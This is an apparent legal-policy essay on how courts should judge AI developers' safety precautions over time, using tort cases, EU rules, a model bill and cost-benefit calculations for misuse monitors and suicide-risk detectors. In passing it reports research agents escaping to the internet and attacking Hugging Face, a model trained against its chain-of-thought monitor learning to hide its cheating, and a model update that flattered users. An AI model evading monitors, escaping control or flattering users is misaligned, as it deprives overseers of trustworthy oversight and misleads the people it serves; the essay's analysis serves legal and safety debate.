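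In *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the trial judge in the Southern District of New York relied on custom. One captain had testified that 90% of coastal tugs carried radios, and the judge found the practice almost universal. On appeal, in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand read the same evidence and found no custom, because only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the others left it to their crews. He still held the tugs at fault, writing that courts decide what care requires because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

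Lawyers usually cite the case for that sentence, but Hand didn't need it. Some tug operators had radios and some didn't, so the owner had no general practice to cite in his defence. Hand's reasons for expecting a radio also set quite a high standard. A set cost little, worked reliably if maintained, and gave the crew warnings they couldn't get any other way. Both captains had said, though one hedged somewhat, that they would have turned back to shelter if they had heard the forecast. Few plaintiffs suing an AI developer will have such good evidence of causation. A jailbreak defence published last month also lacks the track record that radio had by 1928.

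The disagreement between the two judges will probably recur. The trial judge counted tugs with a radio on board, and Hand counted owners who supplied one. In Jane Doe's case, an expert who counts developers with any output monitor may include nearly all of them, while an expert who counts only those with monitors for sexual images of real people may find far fewer. Custom depends on the narrower count, though the broader one still helps prove that a monitor was technically possible.

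### How stability control became standard

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to help a driver who is losing control of a car. Toyota offered it on Lexus models in the 1990s and made it standard on some sport-utility vehicles in 2001 and 2004. It was optional on the 2005 Tundra pickup. William Kim was driving a Tundra without it in 2010 when he went off a mountain road and was left quadriplegic by his injuries.

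Kim's expert said fitting the system would have cost Toyota $300 to $350 per truck, and a Toyota engineer had recommended making it standard. A Toyota manager answered that pickup buyers cared about price and had shown no interest in it. He said that no rival offered it on a 2005 pickup, even as an option, and that carmakers usually sell expensive new technology as an option before making it standard. The jury found for Toyota.

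Kim argued on appeal that the jury should not have heard what competitors did. The California Supreme Court disagreed. Citing *Hooper*, it held that competitors' choices can't settle a strict liability case, because the whole industry may have lagged. But a jury can consider those choices, because they may reflect each company's own research into safety and cost. The jury can also draw an inference against a company that leaves out a feature everyone else includes.

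Justice Dato agreed with the result but was more suspicious of this evidence. He compared it to telling jurors that a product had won an award without telling them the criteria. In his view, a feature's presence in rival products helps prove that it is feasible, but its absence from them can't prove that a design without it is safe. His caution is especially relevant to AI. xAI once named circuit breakers as a possible safeguard and later left them off its list. Unless xAI tested them and kept the results, that omission is weak evidence for a rival that cites it.

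The expected standard kept rising after Toyota sold Kim's truck. In 2007 federal regulators ordered manufacturers to fit stability control to 55% of light vehicles in the 2009 model year, 75% in 2010, 95% in 2011 and all of them from 2012. Selling it only as an option, which a jury found acceptable for a 2005 pickup, was therefore unlawful by the 2012 model year. Kim crashed when the phase-in was well under way, but jurors judged his truck as a 2005 design. That is fair for a truck, because refitting one after it leaves the factory is expensive.

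### A hosted model has no single date of sale

Under both the Texas statute and the AI LEAD Act, the test is what was feasible when the product left the company's control. That moment is hard to date for a service that keeps changing. Suppose a user subscribes to a chatbot in January, the developer retrains the model in March and changes its monitor in May, and the user comes to harm in June. A court that used the January date would be judging a system that no longer existed. Using the June date for everything would mean blaming the developer for not filtering data the model was trained on a year earlier.

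A better approach is to date each safeguard separately, by the developer's last reasonable chance to add it before the injury.

| Safeguard | Last reasonable chance to add it |
|---|---|
| System prompt or crisis message | Days before the injury |
| Output monitor | Weeks or a few months before the injury |
| Refusal or constitutional training | The last time a careful developer would have retrained the model |
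| Filtering of the original training data | The start of the training run |
| Anything trained into downloadable weights | The day of release |

The third row refers to a careful developer because a careless one could otherwise avoid a newer standard by never retraining. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model on any day, so its training schedule is no excuse for keeping a model with a very dangerous fault available.

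Business customers often want a fixed version of a model, because a change can break the software they have built on it. The developer can still replace the monitor around the fixed model, so a customer's wish for stability rarely justifies keeping a monitor from two years ago.

### Duties to update

Under American law, manufacturers have traditionally had few duties after a sale. Under the Restatement, if they later discover a danger, they must sometimes warn buyers, but they generally have to recall a product only if the government orders it. A company that voluntarily recalls a product must do so with care. In California, a jury can also find a manufacturer negligent for not recalling or refitting a product if a reasonable manufacturer would have done so.

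Courts have been cautious about requiring manufacturers to update machines they have already sold, mainly because finding and repairing thousands of them is expensive. That reason largely disappears when a company hosts a model, because it can change the model for every user at once. It still holds for models with downloadable weights, because people who have downloaded them don't have to install a corrected version.

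Updates can also do damage. OpenAI's April 2025 update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users, and an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra stopped refusing some requests that previous models had refused. Developers should therefore have to test updates before releasing them, and a jury should be slow to blame a developer for delaying a patch by two weeks to test it.

### Later improvements as evidence

A plaintiff may want to tell jurors that the developer fixed the problem after she was hurt, but whether she can depends partly on the court. As the Raines' case illustrates, California's state courts allow this evidence in strict liability but not to prove negligence. The Federal Rules of Evidence bar it for both purposes but allow it if the defendant disputes that the fix was feasible. Doe sued in federal court, so she could probably cite a later restriction on Grok only if xAI claimed that the restriction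 had not been feasible. The bar covers only what a company does after the injury, so it doesn't apply to a safeguard that the company had already given to other customers.

Lawmakers adopted such bars because they feared that companies would put off repairs to avoid creating evidence against themselves. The judges in *Ault* thought that a mass producer would be foolish to delay, since more people would be injured and sue. Their reasoning seems right for a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

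The improvement itself proves only so much. An expert has to work out when the developer could first have made it:

earliest feasible date = date the last necessary ingredient appeared + time to build

Suppose a company adds a classifier in October after two months of work, using tools that were public in March. It could have had the classifier by the end of May, so if someone was injured in June, the fix is good evidence that the company was slow. If the classifier instead relied on a discovery published in August, the company could not have added it before October, and the fix is no evidence of slowness.

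### The European rules from 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product-liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, while the old rules still cover earlier ones. The new directive counts software as a product, even when customers use it through the cloud.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The claimant doesn't have to propose a safer design. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes that requirement as mainly American and warns that victims of a complex AI system may find it impossible to prove an alternative design. The directive also lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

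The EU directive's treatment of dates suits hosted models much better than the Texas wording does. A court considers when the product left the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so expectations can rise during a hosted model's life. The position is less clear for downloadable weights. Their developer can still publish corrected files, which arguably counts as control, but under the directive's explanatory recitals it should not be liable when an owner fails to install a safety update. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if nobody supplies it commercially.

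Under the directive, a developer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific knowledge at release or while the product was under its control. Because of the "or", a developer could argue that it only has to prove this for the day of release. But the recital on this defence mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the defence fails if the defect becomes discoverable during that period. The recital also sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't use the defence just because it hadn't read the research.

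This defence covers only defects that could not have been discovered. Every developer knows that people jailbreak language models, so none can say that the weakness was undiscoverable, even if nobody has a complete remedy. A developer would have to argue instead that the public isn't entitled to expect a model that resists every jailbreak, which is a much better argument. Member states can keep existing laws that remove the defence, or remove it for particular kinds of product, so whether a developer can use it may vary between countries.

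The directive imposes no duty to supply updates, according to its recitals. But a developer normally has a defence against liability if the defect probably arose after release, and it loses that defence if the defect consists of a missing safety update that was within its control. A company that stops updating a hosted model therefore takes a large risk, even though it breaks no express duty. The directive also protects companies that improve their products, because a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

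A change generally counts as a new release if it goes beyond what the developer foresaw in its original risk assessment and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Suppose a company launched a chatbot in November 2026 and gave it control of users' bank accounts the following February, which the original assessment had not foreseen. The new rules would probably apply from February. A patch that only made the chatbot safer would not trigger them.

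The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses the phrase "state of the art" more directly. Developers can use the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. In the code, the state of the art is the forefront of research and technology, ahead of best practice. Companies that sign the code commit to a state-of-the-art framework for managing severe risks and to evaluations that are at least state of the art. Their safeguards need only be appropriate, which includes being robust enough against attack.

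That difference makes sense because the newest test usually reveals more than the old one and does little damage if it is poor, while the newest safeguard may fail or make the model worse. Breaching the code would not trigger the directive's presumption of a defect, which applies to breaches of mandatory safety rules. A claimant could still cite the code as evidence of the safety that people are entitled to expect.

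### A bill that goes beyond the state of the art

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states. Under the bill, courts would judge an AI model by the state of the art at the time of the developer's conduct. A model that met that standard could still be found defective if it fell short of a list of practices covering human control, safety and security measures, and testing. The list includes updating or withdrawing a model after an incident and retesting it after a significant change. Following regulations or industry practice would not be a complete defence either.

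Some of this restates *Hooper* and *Kim*, under which custom is already no complete defence. The rule is most useful where developers know how to take a precaution but none does, such as testing whether staff can stop an agent in time. The bill would also make developers keep test results and incident reports for six years and let courts hold missing records against them. Those records would make it much easier to establish what a company knew on a given date.

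The state-of-the-art clause is harder to defend. If the state of the art means the best that anyone can do, a developer that has reached it can do nothing more except withhold the model. For example, the bill calls for safeguards that are "reasonably robust" against people who remove safety training by fine-tuning, but no known method protects downloadable weights from a determined attacker who does this. The institute could answer that "reasonably" leaves room for judgement, or that developers shouldn't release such models. If its position is that they shouldn't be released, legislators ought to debate open release explicitly instead of settling it through a definition of defectiveness.

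The bill would also apply to harm that occurs after it takes effect, however old the model. That is fair for a hosted model, which the developer can still change or switch off, but unfair to somebody who published weights in 2024 and can't recall them. Compliance would remain useful evidence and would reduce the number of people companies injure, so the weakest objection they may raise seems to be that they have less reason to follow a standard that doesn't protect them.

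### Safeguards left out of research models

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while training and experimenting. It also alleges that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

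The allegation resembles Kim's point about Toyota's sport-utility vehicles. A company that already uses a protection in one product can't call it unknown or unavailable, though it may have a reason to leave it out of another. OpenAI has a good reason for switching off refusals, because researchers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack. Government testers switch off safeguards for the same purpose. But that reason doesn't justify leaving out containment or live monitoring. The obvious safer design is to test the model with refusals off, no internet access, and someone monitoring it live.

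OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This may be a reasonable complaint about selective enforcement, but as a defence it conflicts with *Hooper*, since every laboratory may have been too slow. Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued most of the major laboratories together. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies.

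Bonta relies on public nuisance law and the same unfair-competition statute, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Product liability would have fit the case poorly, because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the experimental models and the state is not suing as an injured customer. Under the unfair-competition statute, Bonta can compare OpenAI's conduct with its public assurances about secure testing, and a court could find those assurances misleading without deciding what the state of the art was.

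Nuisance law deals with continuing dangers to the public, so a court can ask what would make OpenAI's testing safe now. It can also cover old conduct. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it decades earlier while knowing the danger. Other courts dislike this use of nuisance law. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to a company's marketing of opioids, partly because it thought regulating products was a job for legislators.

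The state wants an injunction, repayment of money that people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which OpenAI would hardly notice. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer whom the company misled. Otherwise the injunction matters most, and its terms could become a standard for how other laboratories run their tests.

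### The cost of moving too early

If courts expected developers to use a method as soon as somebody published good results, some developers would adopt methods that don't work, and a few would adopt methods that make their models more dangerous.

Training against a model's visible reasoning is the clearest example. A monitor can check a model's chain of thought for signs of cheating or deception, and a developer might be tempted to penalize the model in training whenever the monitor detects them. OpenAI researchers tried this on coding tasks and reported in March 2025 that a model could learn to keep cheating while leaving the plan out of its reasoning. The monitor then raised fewer alarms because the reasoning no longer showed the cheating. A plaintiff's expert could in good faith present fewer alarms as proof of a safer design, and a jury that agreed would push every developer towards disabling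 one of its better warning systems.

A slow rule creates a different problem. If the law requires a method only after most competitors use it, each company has a reason to wait for another to adopt it first. The first adopter pays for the development and risks annoying its users, while the others face no liability until enough of them have adopted it too. Meanwhile, people get hurt in ways that a known method would have prevented.

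A simple calculation helps to decide how long to wait. Let q be the chance that a new method works as reported, N its net benefit per month if it does, and D the damage from adopting it if it doesn't. Suppose that m months of further testing would settle the question. Waiting loses q × N × m on average and avoids an average loss of (1 − q) × D, so it is worthwhile only while

m < (1 − q) × D / (q × N)

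With q at 70%, D at $7 million and N at $1 million a month, the developer can justify three months of testing. If the method would instead prevent $12 million of harm a month, the developer can justify only about a week. Testing should therefore usually be shorter when the harm to be prevented is severe, unless the method could do severe damage itself, such as training that teaches a model to hide its plans, because D then rises too.

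### When AI systems produce the methods

New methods may soon appear much faster than courts or anyone else can evaluate them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that did alignment research at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

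Using AI agents to look for fixes could widen what counts as available. A plaintiff in Texas could argue that a fix nobody had yet published was still "reasonably achievable" because a large developer could have set its own agents to look for one. The argument is plausible for a failure that the developer already knew about and could measure, but much weaker for failures that nobody knows how to score. Success in a small open model also doesn't guarantee success in a large commercial one.

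Plaintiffs will also have far more methods to choose from after an injury. If agents test 200 useless methods, each with a 5% chance of looking effective by luck, about ten will look effective, and an expert searching the literature could find one that seems to fit the case. A single good result, the bottom step of the maturity scale, should count for even less when agents can produce hundreds of them.

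### Triggers and a grace period

Courts and legislators could make the timing more predictable by tying it to events that outsiders can observe. A reasonable rule would start the clock on a method once all of these are true:

- somebody has published enough detail for a competent team to build it
- people independent of the inventor have confirmed the effect, using adaptive attacks if the harm comes from skilled attackers
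- there are published figures for its running cost, false refusals and effect on useful performance
- a company can buy it or download it, or two comparable developers already run it in their products

A company that has confirmed the benefit in its own tests, or already uses the method in another product, should not be allowed to wait for these events. Its deadline for adopting the method should run from when it learned that the method worked. Otherwise a developer could keep a good safeguard secret and cite the lack of published evidence as its excuse. This stricter rule gives companies a reason to avoid testing, the problem that worries Ramakrishnan, so it needs to be paired with a duty to test.

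Developers then need time to build the safeguard and check it. The periods below are suggestions, and a legislator could reasonably choose others.

| Worst harm the method addresses | Large developer | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Mass casualties or attacks on vital systems | 1 month | 2 months |
| Death or serious injury to individuals | 3 months | 6 months |
| Lesser harm | 6 months | 12 months |

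Six months for a small company matches the longest time DoorDash said it would need to switch models. Carmakers had years to fit stability control, but they had to redesign vehicles and factories. These shorter periods would suit monitors and changes to the service around a model. Methods that require retraining should be due by the next training update a careful developer would make. If waiting until then would be unsafe, the developer should restrict the dangerous feature in the meantime.

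The period for adopting a monitor against biological weapons had arguably begun by January 2026. The method was public, Anthropic and OpenAI both ran such monitors, and the UK's AI Security Institute had found that experts took much longer to break the best-protected systems. A large developer would then have had until February to adopt one.

The allowance for small companies is the most debatable part. Someone poisoned by following a small company's advice is harmed just as much, and the EU directive doesn't reduce small firms' liability to victims. It only lets small software makers agree with their business customers that the customers won't seek reimbursement from them. The best argument for the allowance is that a company with five engineers can't integrate and test a monitor as fast as Google can. That argument is weak when the small company has chosen to release something exceptionally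 dangerous, so the first row allows only one extra month.

Expectations should also be able to fall. If a new attack defeats a monitor and nobody can repair it, a developer that leaves the monitor out a month later may be acting sensibly, but only if the monitor no longer stops misuse by ordinary users either. Usually it will still stop that misuse, and the developer should keep it running while looking for something better.

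## Weighing benefit against cost: worked cases

Courts will rarely have good numbers for deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Judge Hand's formula, corrected for safeguards that remove only part of a risk, still gives the right comparison. Most developers already have some protection, so the dispute is usually about whether to add another safeguard or use a stricter setting.

Let C₁ be the yearly cost of the developer's present safeguards and P₁ the yearly probability of harm with them. Let C₂ and P₂ be the same figures with the proposed addition, and L the size of the harm. The addition is due when

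C₂ − C₁ < (P₁ − P₂) × L

Economists compare costs and benefits at the margin, weighing the cost of each added precaution against the additional harm it prevents. Suppose a monitor costs $4 million a year and prevents $20 million of expected harm, and a stricter threshold would cost another $5 million and prevent another $2 million. The developer needs the monitor but can reasonably leave the threshold alone, because tightening it would cost more than the harm it prevents. A plaintiff could obscure this by citing only the totals for the strict version, which prevents $22 million of harm for $9 million.

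Dividing the added cost by L gives the break-even point, the smallest fall in the yearly probability of a disaster that would justify the safeguard. Jurors then only have to decide whether the safeguard would lower that probability by more than this amount, and don't have to agree on the probability itself.

### Case one: a monitor for weapons

Assume that a hosted model handles 10 million exchanges a day and has a daily computing bill of $1 million. Assume also that each false refusal costs 10 cents, that every blocked exchange is a false refusal, and that the monitor guards against a $10 billion harm. The monitor's own figures come from Anthropic, whose 2026 system adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of exchanges. Its daily cost is

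1% × $1,000,000 + 0.05% × 10,000,000 × $0.10 = $10,500

or about $3.8 million a year. Divided by $10 billion, that gives a break-even point of about 0.04 percentage points. The monitor would be worth its cost if it cut the yearly probability of the harm from 0.10% to 0.05%, for example.

With the 2025 system's figures, 23.7% and 0.38%, the same calculation gives $240,800 a day, or about $88 million a year. The break-even point rises to about 0.9 percentage points. A developer could therefore have had a defensible reason to leave out the monitor in early 2025 and a much weaker one a year later, even if the danger stayed the same.

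The 0.38% isn't the same measure as the 0.05%, which comes from live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for the older design on live traffic. Using that figure lowers the older design's yearly cost only from $87.9 million to $86.8 million, because nearly all of the cost is computing.

The table shows the break-even point, in percentage points a year, when one assumption changes at a time.

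| Changed assumption | 2026 monitor | 2025 monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| Each false refusal costs $10 | 0.22 | 2.3 |
| Staff cost another $5 million a year | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| The harm is $1 billion | 0.4 | 8.8 |
| The harm is $1.42 trillion | 0.0003 | 0.006 |

The size of the harm matters far more than the other assumptions. The overhead could also matter, because Anthropic's 1% figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4, and the same monitor would probably add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model. At 5% overhead, the 2026 monitor would cost about $18 million a year and break even at 0.18 points.

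### Putting a value on a death

US regulators compare deaths with costs using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent an average of one death. That is the current value in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and incomes have risen.

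The $10 billion harm in case one equals about 700 deaths at $14.2 million per death. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cause $1.42 trillion in harm, not counting illness or economic damage, which is the figure in the table's last row. A developer that estimates the harm from a biological attack at $10 billion is therefore assuming quite a small attack.

Civil courts don't normally use this figure. California's standard instructions give jurors factors to weigh rather than a formula, and wrongful-death damages mainly compensate relatives for lost support and companionship. An expert could still use the regulators' figure to show what a careful company would have spent on prevention.

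Regulators disagree about the details. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that doubled the value for people under 18 in some of its calculations. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 because the doubling rested on only four studies, other agencies use one value for all ages, and the value assigned to a person would halve on their 18th birthday (Federal Register, 2026). The commission also feared losing in court. In 2023 a federal appeals court had overturned its rule on window coverings, partly because of arithmetic mistakes in the analysis.

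In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying its earlier practice had given the public "false precision" (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). Newsday reports that under the previous administration, the agency had estimated up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent on reducing fine particles. The EPA fairly criticized its single estimates for lacking ranges, but the obvious remedy is to publish the ranges, because a harm without a dollar value is easily treated as zero when everything else in the comparison has one. Likewise, a developer that says a catastrophe is too uncertain to put a dollar value on should publish a range.

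### Probabilities that nobody can measure

There is no record of AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate a rate, so the best available numbers are forecasts. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

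In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk of an epidemic caused by individuals or very small groups, with and without an AI that could coach them in both laboratory work and planning. He combined separate estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how often authorities would stop them, how often an attack would spread, and how many people would die. He put the yearly probability of an epidemic at 0.15% without AI help and 1.0% with it, which means about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. His 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. The median estimates from eleven reviewers were 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it.

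The central estimates are fairly close, but they aren't fully independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped run Righetti's survey. They also cover risk for the whole world, not the part due to one company. The institute's median expert thought a package of measures could cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, or by 0.85 percentage points. The package included safeguards against jailbreaks, a ban on releasing the weights of leading models, and a requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. If we assume that one developer accounts for a fifth of that reduction, and its monitor for a quarter of the developer's share, the monitor lowers the risk by about 0.04 points.

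For a $10 billion harm, that reduction barely justifies the 2026 monitor and is far too small to justify the 2025 one. But the forecasters were asked about epidemics that would cost at least $1.42 trillion, and at that size the benefit of either monitor easily exceeds its cost. If the reduction were 100 times smaller, the 2026 monitor would still be worth its cost, but the 2025 one would not.

An expert who is unsure of a probability should use the average of the possibilities, not the middle one. Suppose a monitor is equally likely to reduce the yearly risk of a $10 billion harm by 0.001, 0.01 or 1 percentage point. At the middle value, it prevents an expected $1 million of harm each year, which is less than its $3.8 million cost. At the average, about 0.34 points, it prevents $34 million. Almost all of that comes from the 1-point possibility, so a court should ask what evidence supports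 it. Otherwise a plaintiff could justify any safeguard by imagining a large enough disaster. Splitting the estimate into parts, as Righetti does, helps opposing experts identify where they disagree.

### Case two: a detector for users in crisis

Assume that a chatbot has 10 million weekly users and that 1 in 10,000 of them, or 1,000 people, is in immediate danger of suicide in a given week. Assume also that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. If π is the share of users in danger, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

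πd / (πd + (1 − π)f) ≈ 1.6%

The detector finds 800 people in danger and wrongly flags about 50,000 others. False alarms outnumber correct alerts mostly because real crises are rare (the base rate is low). Catching every crisis would raise the share of correct alerts only to 2%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would raise it to 14%.

To compare possible responses to an alert, assume that a person in danger has a 1% chance of dying that week, and value each death at $14.2 million. A response that removes a fifth of the danger is then worth

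1% × 20% × $14.2 million = $28,400

for each correct alert. The table compares four responses. The reductions in danger and the costs of a false alarm are assumptions, and the costs include distress and lost trust.

| Response to an alert | Danger removed | Cost of each false alarm | Weekly benefit | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive message on screen | 2% | $0.05 | $2.3 million | $2,500 |
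| Call to a relative | 20% | $500 | $22.7 million | $25 million |
| Police visit | 30% | $3,000 | $34.1 million | $150 million |
| Staff review, then a call to a relative | 20% | $500 if staff call | $20.4 million | $1.4 million |

The last row assumes that reviewing an alert costs $2 and that staff dismiss 95% of false alerts and 10% of real ones. Staff would miss 80 people who needed help but avoid more than 47,000 needless calls. A plaintiff who argues that the company should have alerted someone would benefit from including this review in her proposed design.

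The on-screen message and the reviewed call would still be worth their cost if the chance of death were a tenth of the assumed value. The reviewed call would also be worth its cost if staff dismissed only half of the false alerts, but not if both were true. The police visit would be worth its cost only if a false alarm cost less than about $680.

The benefits and costs of the unreviewed call are too close for this method to settle the question. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.4% would make the call worthwhile, and so would doubling the value assigned to each life, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission briefly did for minors. A jury could reasonably decide either way on such a design, and an expert who claims the numbers settle the question is overstating them.

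### Case three: adding a second safeguard

If a company already shows the on-screen message, adding a call to a relative prevents fewer deaths than the number in the table, because the message has already helped some of the same people. The same problem arises whenever a plaintiff proposes a second safeguard.

If the $10 billion harm has a 0.5% yearly probability without safeguards, the expected harm is $50 million a year. Safeguard A misses 10% of the attacks that would cause it, so $5 million remains. Safeguard B costs $3 million a year and misses 20% when used alone, so it would prevent $40 million of expected harm. But a developer that already has A can prevent at most another $5 million by adding B.

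The real gain depends on whether A and B miss the same attacks. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

| Correlation ρ (assumed) | Attacks that both miss | Expected harm left | Harm prevented by adding B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | $1 million | $4 million |
| 0.25 | 5% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 0.5 | 8% | $4 million | $1 million |
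| 0.67 | 10% | $5 million | Nothing |

B is worth its $3 million only if the correlation is below about 0.17. At 0.67, the highest possible value here, B catches nothing that A missed. If the harm were $1.42 trillion, though, B would prevent $142 million a year even at a correlation of 0.5. Overlap is therefore a good reason to leave out a second safeguard when the harm is moderate, but rarely when it is catastrophic.

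Developers can measure how much two safeguards overlap in the attacks they miss. Cunningham and colleagues tested pairs of classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. An activation probe and a separate classifier agreed less in how they ranked the exchanges than two separate classifiers did. Adding the probe to a separate classifier also reduced successful attacks much more than adding another separate classifier did. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data they used to score it. An attacker who studies both safeguards will also look for inputs that beat both, so the overlap may be larger in a real attack than in the recorded ones.

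A developer with neither safeguard shouldn't be able to use this argument against both, rejecting A because B would prevent most of the same harm and B because A would. A fair comparison measures each safeguard against the product as sold, with neither in place. Added on its own, A would prevent $45 million of expected harm a year and B would prevent $40 million, so leaving out both is hard to excuse unless both are very expensive.

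### Harm to outsiders and benefits to others

Nearly everyone killed in an epidemic that a chatbot helped cause would never have used the chatbot. Suppose the company's customers suffer 5% of the damage. If the company counts only that share, the break-even point for the 2026 monitor rises from 0.04 to 0.77 percentage points, which makes a cheap safeguard look optional. A court should count foreseeable harm to everyone, even if the company did not.

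Benefits can also go to people who pay the company nothing. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If an average answer is worth $1 to society, earns the developer 5 cents, and causes 20 cents of expected harm, society gains from it. But under strict liability the developer would pay 20 cents to earn 5, so it would train the model to refuse. Under negligence it would pay only if giving the answer was unreasonable, so it could let the model help.

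The opposing view dates back at least to *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English case about a fire started by sparks from a steam traction engine. The court thought that a machine that couldn't earn enough to pay for the damage it caused should be suppressed. Modern defenders of strict liability, including Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil, would have the government subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the decision about the medicine, since the developer would keep the subsidy and still save 15 cents by refusing. Only a subsidy for that particular kind of answer would work, and governments are unlikely to run thousands of such specific subsidies.

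His argument is stronger for individual answers. In a negligence case, developers might claim vague benefits to humanity to justify leaving out any safeguard, so they should have to show which benefits the safeguard would reduce. In case one, valuing each refused exchange at $10 instead of 10 cents raises the 2026 monitor's break-even point to only 0.22 points.

### Duties that should not depend on the sums

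Many people find it offensive to weigh a death against a computing bill, and juries can punish companies for doing so. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a boy suffered severe burns when another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind and its fuel tank leaked. Jurors heard that Ford's managers knew of inexpensive ways to make the tank safer and had put them off to save money. They awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, which a California appeals court upheld. A developer might reasonably worry that written calculations like the ones above would be used against it in court.

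The moral objection is partly about fairness. The savings from leaving out a safeguard are spread over millions of customers, while a few people, who may never have used the product, lose their lives. If costs and benefits are simply added up, enough small conveniences can outweigh any number of deaths, and it isn't obvious that they should. Legislators sometimes share this doubt. Congress has exempted some child-safety rules from cost-benefit tests, including those under Reese's Law, a 2022 statute on button batteries, which can kill children who swallow them. California's law on companion chatbots likewise requires a protocol for suicidal users, with no test of what each referral is worth.

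But a duty that ignores the drawbacks of safety measures has no limit. Taken literally, it would require a chatbot to refuse every question about medicine, which would also harm people who needed the answers. Choosing between a monitor that misses 3% of attacks and one that misses 2% requires some comparison of benefits and drawbacks.

Cost-benefit calculations are least appropriate when the company knows who is in danger. The value of a statistical life comes from small risks spread over many people, and was never meant to put a price on an identified person's life. If a company's software has flagged the same boy's messages for weeks, the company's duty to respond shouldn't depend on whether the average alert justifies a $500 call.
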